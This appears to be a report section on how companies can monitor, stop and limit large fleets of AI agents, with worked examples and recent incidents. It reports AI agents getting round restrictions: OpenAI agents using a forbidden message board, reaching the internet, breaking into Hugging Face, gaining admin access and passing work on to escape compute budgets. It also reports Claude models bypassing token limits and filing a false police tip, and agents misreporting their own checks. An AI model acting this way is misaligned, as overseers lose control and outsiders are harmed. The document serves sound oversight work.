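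Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks that talk of outside audits is premature. She argues that companies rarely make structured claims about risk that an auditor could verify or refute, and that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control. That is a fair objection to a claim like "our monitoring is robust", but a deployer whose main worry is duplicate refunds can be more specific. It can report the share of tasks its monitor read last month, the share of planted errors the monitor caught, the number of alerts the monitor raised, and the number of those alerts that nobody opened. An auditor could check all four figures in the logs.

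### Summarising thousands of records

A monitor that flags single records will miss problems that appear only when someone looks at many together. Anthropic's recursive summarising tool uses a model to summarise records and then summarise the summaries. In the example fleet, a model could summarise each of the 40,000 records, combine the summaries in groups of 20 to make 2,000, and combine those in groups of 20 to make 100, each covering 400 tasks. At 200 words each, one person could read all 100 in 80 minutes.

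The summaries would give the supervisor an overview that no sample could. If agents working on refunds keep retrying after a time-out, or 30 customers complain about the same form, several summaries will probably mention the problem. The supervisor can then ask for the records behind the pattern.

A summary of many tasks is likely to omit a single bad one. A 200-word summary of 400 tasks has only half a word per task, so the summariser has to leave out nearly everything. If each of three levels of summary keeps an important detail 90% of the time, the detail reaches the reader 73% of the time. A reader who sees no mention of unauthorised payments can't tell whether there were none or the summariser thought them too minor to include.

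Summaries can also repeat an agent's mistaken account of its own work. If an agent wrote "refund issued after checking for duplicates" without having checked, the summary may report that agents checked for duplicates. The summariser should work from the recorded commands and replies where possible, and link each statement to the records that support it. The supervisor can then pick ten statements at random and open one supporting record for each, which takes an hour.

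Some questions need a count rather than a summary. The team should use ordinary software to search the payment log for orders with two refunds, because a model summarising 400 records may get the number wrong. A model is more useful for questions that need judgement about every record, such as whether the customer had asked for the refund. Asking it the same specific question 40,000 times, once per record, and counting the answers gives it much less discretion over what to report than asking for a summary.

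### Whether AI can oversee AI

Some people think automated monitoring is the only option left. Emre Kazim argues this in SiliconANGLE's *Human-in-the-loop has hit the wall* (2026). He is co-chief executive of Holistic AI, an AI governance company with a commercial interest in that conclusion. He says a fraud-detection model may evaluate millions of transactions an hour, too many for people to meaningfully supervise one at a time. He proposes that people set the rules and thresholds, decide when systems must stop, and answer for the results, while AI does the monitoring.

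Critics object that this is like asking the police to govern themselves. Kazim replies that the comparison holds only if the oversight is opaque and self-referential. He wants the monitor to be independent of what it watches, and every action to be logged, inspectable and reversible.

He is right about volume, since the example company would need 667 reviewers to read everything. His conditions are harder to meet, because developers that monitor their models with other models from the same family are not clearly independent in his sense, and a cleared payment isn't reversible.

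In *OpenAI shares some alignment problems*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes OpenAI's monitoring but rejects it as a medium- or long-term answer. He objects that OpenAI knows its models will sometimes work around instructions and restrictions to finish a task, and is relying on its monitors to keep catching workarounds that get better with each model. He thinks it should fix the models instead. This argument applies most strongly to developers, who can change how a model behaves. A company that rents its agents can't retrain them, so it can only monitor them, restrict what they may do or stop using them.

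A monitor can share the agents' blind spots because it runs on a similar model or because it sees the same information. A monitor reading one refund record at a time would have missed the 300 duplicates whatever model it ran on, but a simple program with access to the payment provider's log would have found them. Giving the monitor information that the agents didn't have may often help more than changing its model.

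Somebody still has to check the monitor, but that is a smaller job than checking 40,000 separate pieces of work a day, which nobody can do. Five people can test one monitor with 400 planted cases a month. However, a single fault in the monitor can affect every record at once, and the company may not notice for months unless it keeps testing.

Kazim objects that human review at best explains failures "after the damage is done". The same objection applies to a monitor that reads finished records. Even if the example company matched OpenAI's 30 minutes for getting a severe case to a person, its agents would complete another 833 tasks in the meantime.

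## Stopping agents in time and limiting how many run

After a monitor flags a bad task, the agents keep working until a person or a program stops them. In 30 minutes, the example fleet completes 833 more tasks. The delay has four stages: noticing the problem, escalating it to someone with authority to act, deciding what to do, and stopping the agents.

Suppose the 500 refund agents start paying customers twice at 1:00 a.m. and the company's response takes half an hour.

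| Stage | What happens | Minutes | Refund tasks finished meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing | The monitor reads a finished record and flags it | 12 | 83 |
| Escalating | A page reaches the night supervisor | 3 | 21 |
| Deciding | The supervisor reads the record and checks the order | 10 | 69 |
| Stopping | The supervisor cancels the agents' authority and their last tokens expire | 5 | 35 |

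A faster stop button could prevent at most 35 of these 208 tasks. If the page instead goes to someone who is asleep until 6 a.m., the agents finish nearly 2,000 more tasks.

The American trading firm Knight Capital lost time at several of these stages in August 2012, when faulty software began sending unwanted orders to the stock market. The US Securities and Exchange Commission later found that Knight's systems had sent staff 97 emails mentioning an error before trading opened. Knight had not designed the emails as alerts, and staff did not act on them. Once trading began, staff tried a repair that made the problem worse. Knight lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes.

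### Warnings that did not stop the agents

OpenAI had several warnings before its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. It was running tens of thousands of agents on a cybersecurity test and meant each to work alone. About 1,200 of them used an unauthorised message board between 7 and 13 July, according to Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the independent investigation by METR and Redwood Research. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports that they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

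OpenAI had not allowed these agents to communicate, so a single message was reason enough to investigate. Nobody needed to read all 70,000 items, which would have taken 194 hours at ten seconds each, or more than six days for a team of five. The dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*.

| Date | Warning | Response |
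|---|---|---|
| Late May | One team sees an agent using a message board and agents reaching the internet without permission | The leaders who handle the July incident remain unaware of the board |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert, and responders trace it to the test | On-call staff advise that the run need not stop |
| 5 July | A shared service has failed, and OpenAI opens a security incident | Staff repair the service, and tests resume on 7 July |
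| 16 July | Hugging Face announces a break-in | OpenAI contacts it the next day, as a customer asking about its own data |
| 19 July | A security tool raises another alert at 12:03 UTC | Staff begin stopping the runs at 17:37 UTC |

OpenAI stopped the test about seven weeks after it first noticed the problem. The last alert arrived six days after the break-in at Hugging Face ended.

Even then, more than five and a half hours passed before staff began stopping the runs. During that time, the agents gained further access to OpenAI's own systems. The example fleet would finish about 9,300 tasks in the same period.

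OpenAI's monitors were not running on these tests. OpenAI says its current monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. This estimate may partly reflect hindsight, because OpenAI has improved its monitoring since then. An earlier alert would also have helped only if someone had then stopped the test, which the responders in June chose not to do.

### Pausing unless someone can show the alert is false

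In June, the tests continued because nobody had made a strong enough case for stopping them. For the most severe alerts, OpenAI now requires responders to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes of being paged that the alert is false.

The 30 minutes start when the page arrives. OpenAI has a separate goal of notifying staff within 30 minutes after concerning activity is discovered, so agents could run for an hour before anyone has to pause them. In that hour, the example fleet would finish 1,667 tasks. The rule also depends on how the monitor rates an alert. If it had rated the June activity as moderate, responders would still have been free to let the run continue.

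OpenAI now requires these monitors on training and tests in which its more capable models can use tools. It is also clarifying who can stop a run or approve a restart, and writing rules for when staff must escalate a concern and which teams must respond.

### When nobody notices for months

Anthropic took far longer to notice its models' break-ins than to stop the tests. The company began reviewing its cybersecurity tests on 23 July, found signs that its models had reached the internet, and stopped all such tests the same day. The earliest of the three break-ins it first reported dated from April, and a fourth, from January, came to light only in August.

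Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes less serious cases. Claude models ran commands on a server by exploiting a basic software flaw, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade a tool's limits. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal, and says it notified each agency and briefed the White House.

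On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted an invented tip about an unsolved murder through a Philadelphia police form. It was generating and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Its instructions prohibited logging in, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but didn't prohibit submitting forms.

Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September and told the police on 7 October, according to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026). By these dates, Anthropic took 72 days to notice the tip and another nine to report it. The police called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident" unacceptable. The tip did little damage because the police system had marked it as spam and never forwarded it to detectives.

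A stop button would not have helped here, because the agent submitted the form long before anyone knew. In the example, a fault that spoils four tasks a day would spoil 288 in 72 days. Anthropic has turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring can "reliably catch behaviors like these", as Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports. If a company can't notice a harmful action in time, removing the agents' ability to take that action is safer.

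### Ways to stop an agent

Pausing a task is the mildest way to stop an agent. The harness lets the current action finish, saves the agent's state, and waits for someone to resume or cancel the task. If the alert was false, the agent continues where it left off. But a supervisor can pause only agents whose harness the company controls, which may exclude those inside a vendor's software.

Withdrawing an agent's credentials makes other systems reject its requests, so this works even if the harness is faulty. The supervisor should also pause the agent, because it may look for a way around the block, as Claude did when it lacked a token.

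Halting a whole fleet works best in a fixed order. The supervisor first blocks new agents from starting, then stops the running agents and their subagents, and then compares whatever is still running with the company's inventory. If the supervisor stops the running agents first, a scheduler may replace them. OpenAI reported on 23 July that it had shut down every workload using the family of models behind most of the attack, but six days later it found another version still running. It is now building tools to halt all tests of a given type at once.

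Bill McDermott, chief executive of the software company ServiceNow, thinks companies need a "kill switch" for AI, according to *AI let ServiceNow reduce headcount* (Kobie, 2026). But the switch speeds up only the last of the four stages.

Software can stop an agent without waiting for a person to decide. Anthropic has built a classifier that detects when a model tries to escape a test environment or unexpectedly gets internet access. The classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a human. This can prevent harm that takes only seconds, such as the deletion of PocketOS's database. OpenAI is working on software that ends a test if the people it pages don't answer, and eventually wants severe problems to trigger a shutdown without any human involvement.

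A small team could build a simpler version. The example fleet could have permission to run for one hour at a time, and the supervisor on duty would click to renew it. If the supervisor falls asleep, the agents pause within the hour. Trains have long had similar devices that stop them if the driver lets go of a handle. The click shows only that someone is awake, since a tired supervisor can renew the permission without looking at anything.

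Whatever method a team uses, the controls should run on systems the agents can't reach. In July, OpenAI's agents gained administrator access to part of the infrastructure that supported their own tests.

When the team tests its supervisors with a task designed to go wrong, it should time each stage until the agent and its subagents have stopped. It should run some of these tests at 3 a.m.

### What false stops cost

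An automatic stop can also interrupt agents that have done nothing wrong. The monitor that the example team could support raises about 100 false alarms a day. The table is based on the assumptions that each one triggers a 30-minute pause while a person checks it, and that paused agents raise no new alarms.

| What the alarm pauses | Agents paused | Share of the fleet's output lost |
|---|---|---|
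| Only the flagged agent | 1 | 0.1% |
| Every agent of the same design | 500 | 34% |
| The whole fleet | 2,000 | 68% |

If every alarm paused the whole fleet for half an hour, the agents would work for an average of 14 minutes between pauses, and the company would soon switch off the monitor. Pausing only the flagged agent would lose a negligible amount of work, so the company can do that even on weak evidence.

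Stopping more agents at once requires stronger evidence. The team might pause all the refund agents if the monitor flags three of them for the same reason within ten minutes, but halt the whole fleet only for a severe alert, such as an agent escaping its permitted network. One false half-hour halt of the whole fleet each month would reduce the month's output by about 0.07%.

Stopping agents can cause problems besides lost output. An agent may stop halfway through changing a record, so each design needs a safe stopping point where the agent either completes the change or undoes it. When a halted fleet restarts, hundreds of agents may ask questions at once, so the team should restart them in batches. An outsider could also cause false stops deliberately by sending emails that the monitor flags as suspicious. Such an attack achieves little if each email pauses only one agent.

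A justified stop can be far more expensive. After the July incident, OpenAI paused some of its training, and its largest planned run was still on hold at the end of August. The company acknowledges "significant cost and delays" to its research. A company that expects this has a reason to treat early warnings as harmless, so people who aren't responsible for the project's deadlines should be able to order a stop.

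### Limiting what agents can do before they stop

Because every stop takes some time, the deployer should also limit how much harm agents can do before it takes effect. If the worst loss from one action is known, the fastest rate the company can allow is

highest rate = acceptable loss ÷ (response time × largest loss per action).

Suppose the company can accept losing $10,000 to faulty refunds of up to $200 each. If the team takes 30 minutes to respond, the payment system should allow no more than 1.67 refunds a minute, or 2,400 a day, which is less than half the 5,000 the agents normally pay. If the team responds within ten minutes, the limit rises to five a minute, or 7,200 a day, which is enough unless customers' requests bunch together. The company can therefore choose between responding faster, paying fewer refunds and accepting a larger loss.

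The payment system has to enforce this limit. Together, the refund agents usually finish about seven tasks a minute, but one stuck in a loop could issue hundreds of refunds a minute.

Limits on computing power work poorly if they apply to each agent separately, because an agent can pass its work to another. In the July incident, according to Axios, the agent that created the message board handed its accumulated work to a successor with more resources as its own computing budget ran down. A budget for the whole test would have counted the computing power both agents used.

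Caps on subagents have the same weakness. If each agent may start up to ten subagents, and those subagents can start their own, one agent can have 111,110 descendants within five levels. A single limit for the whole job is safer. The harness could allow 50 agents at once per job, counting all levels together, and start another only when one finishes or a person raises the limit.

### Adding agents only as review capacity grows

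The example team has already allocated all 300 of its daily reviews, including 36 held in reserve for busy days. Its 2,000 agents produce 104 alerts a day, or about one for every 19 agents. A sixth reviewer would add 60 reviews, enough for the alerts from about 1,150 more agents. If the new agents did riskier work and one task in 50 needed a person's approval, that reviewer could support only about 130 of them.

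The rule also has to apply when the team shrinks. If one of the five people leaves, the team loses 60 reviews a day. If it keeps its other checks and its reserve, it can handle the alerts from only about 850 agents, so the company has to shrink the fleet, cut back on the other checks or find a replacement.

Before each expansion, the team should check not only that reviewers have enough hours, but also that they still catch planted errors, that no alerts have gone unopened, and that agents didn't wait too long in the worst hour. It could then add a few hundred agents and watch the same figures for a month before adding more.

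Theoretical work offers some support for adjusting the number of agents when conditions change. *Monitoring Teams of AI Agents* (Ray, 2025) uses an economic model in which a system designer chooses how many agents to employ and how strongly to reward them. Each agent chooses how much effort to exert, at a cost that rises with the square of that effort.

Ray proves that the best team size depends on conditions such as uncertainty and the cost of resources, while the best rewards stay the same. If the work becomes less predictable, for example, the designer should change the team's size but not the rewards. The result still holds when the designer uses an AI supervisor that can learn more about the agents' output by putting more effort into monitoring. Ray also finds that the best supervisors should oversee the best agents.

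The model assumes that the agents are identical and respond to rewards, and that the supervisor is self-interested and needs rewards of its own. Ray has not tested it on real agents. A company that rents its agents can't easily change what they respond to, so team size may still be the main thing it can control. But the model leaves out ethics and social impacts, and its supervisor is an AI system rather than a person who can review 60 cases a day. The example company therefore can't use it to work out how many agents five people can safely oversee.

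### Should large swarms be illegal?

The management scholar Tom Davenport would set a much lower limit by law. *It's the Agents, Stupid!* (Davenport, 2026) argues that large swarms of agents "should be outlawed". He isn't against agents in general, but thinks they need a human in the loop to behave well, which is possible only with "perhaps fewer than ten". With more than that, he argues, no person or group could keep track of everything the agents do, and the potential for mischief seems to grow with their number.

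His figure is reasonable if keeping track means reading everything. In the example, one person can read every record from three agents, so all five people can cover 15. The drone pilots in the FleetScape study also lost much of their awareness when they went from five drones to ten. His figure makes less sense for people who only answer agents' questions, since Waymo has about one remote assistant for every 43 vehicles.

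A ban would also give up work that only large groups can do quickly. About 10,000 agents worked on the Navier–Stokes proof. Even if they all ran for only one day, nine agents would need about three years to do as much work.

Counting agents would also be difficult. A law that counted only agents designed to cooperate would have allowed OpenAI's July test, because OpenAI meant those agents to work separately. A law that counted every agent a company runs would forbid most customer service fleets. Users may also not know how many agents they have started. Mollick (2026), in *The Dot and the Swarm*, had expected that people would need to design how groups of agents work together, but found that AI can now organise them itself. A ban would therefore have to apply to the companies that supply the software.

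The most serious objection is that danger depends more on what agents can reach than on how many there are. A single agent deleted PocketOS's database, and another sent the police a false tip. Both agents would have been legal under Davenport's limit. Bariach and Law argue in *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms* (2026) that once agents begin to collaborate, safety will depend on the world they share. A deployer can act on this by restricting which services, files and credentials its agents share.

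Davenport could fairly answer that such restrictions failed in July, when OpenAI's agents got around both the one meant to keep them apart and the one meant to keep them offline. OpenAI concludes that pooling their work made the agents far more capable than any one of them alone. The number of agents may matter little while the other controls hold, but having many of them can make a failure much worse.

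That is a good argument for a low cap in some settings, such as tests of highly capable models with their safeguards reduced, but it doesn't justify a limit of ten for agents that sort invoices and can't make payments. For most companies, a limit based on how many cases their people can review would address Davenport's concern more directly, because it would tighten as the work became riskier.
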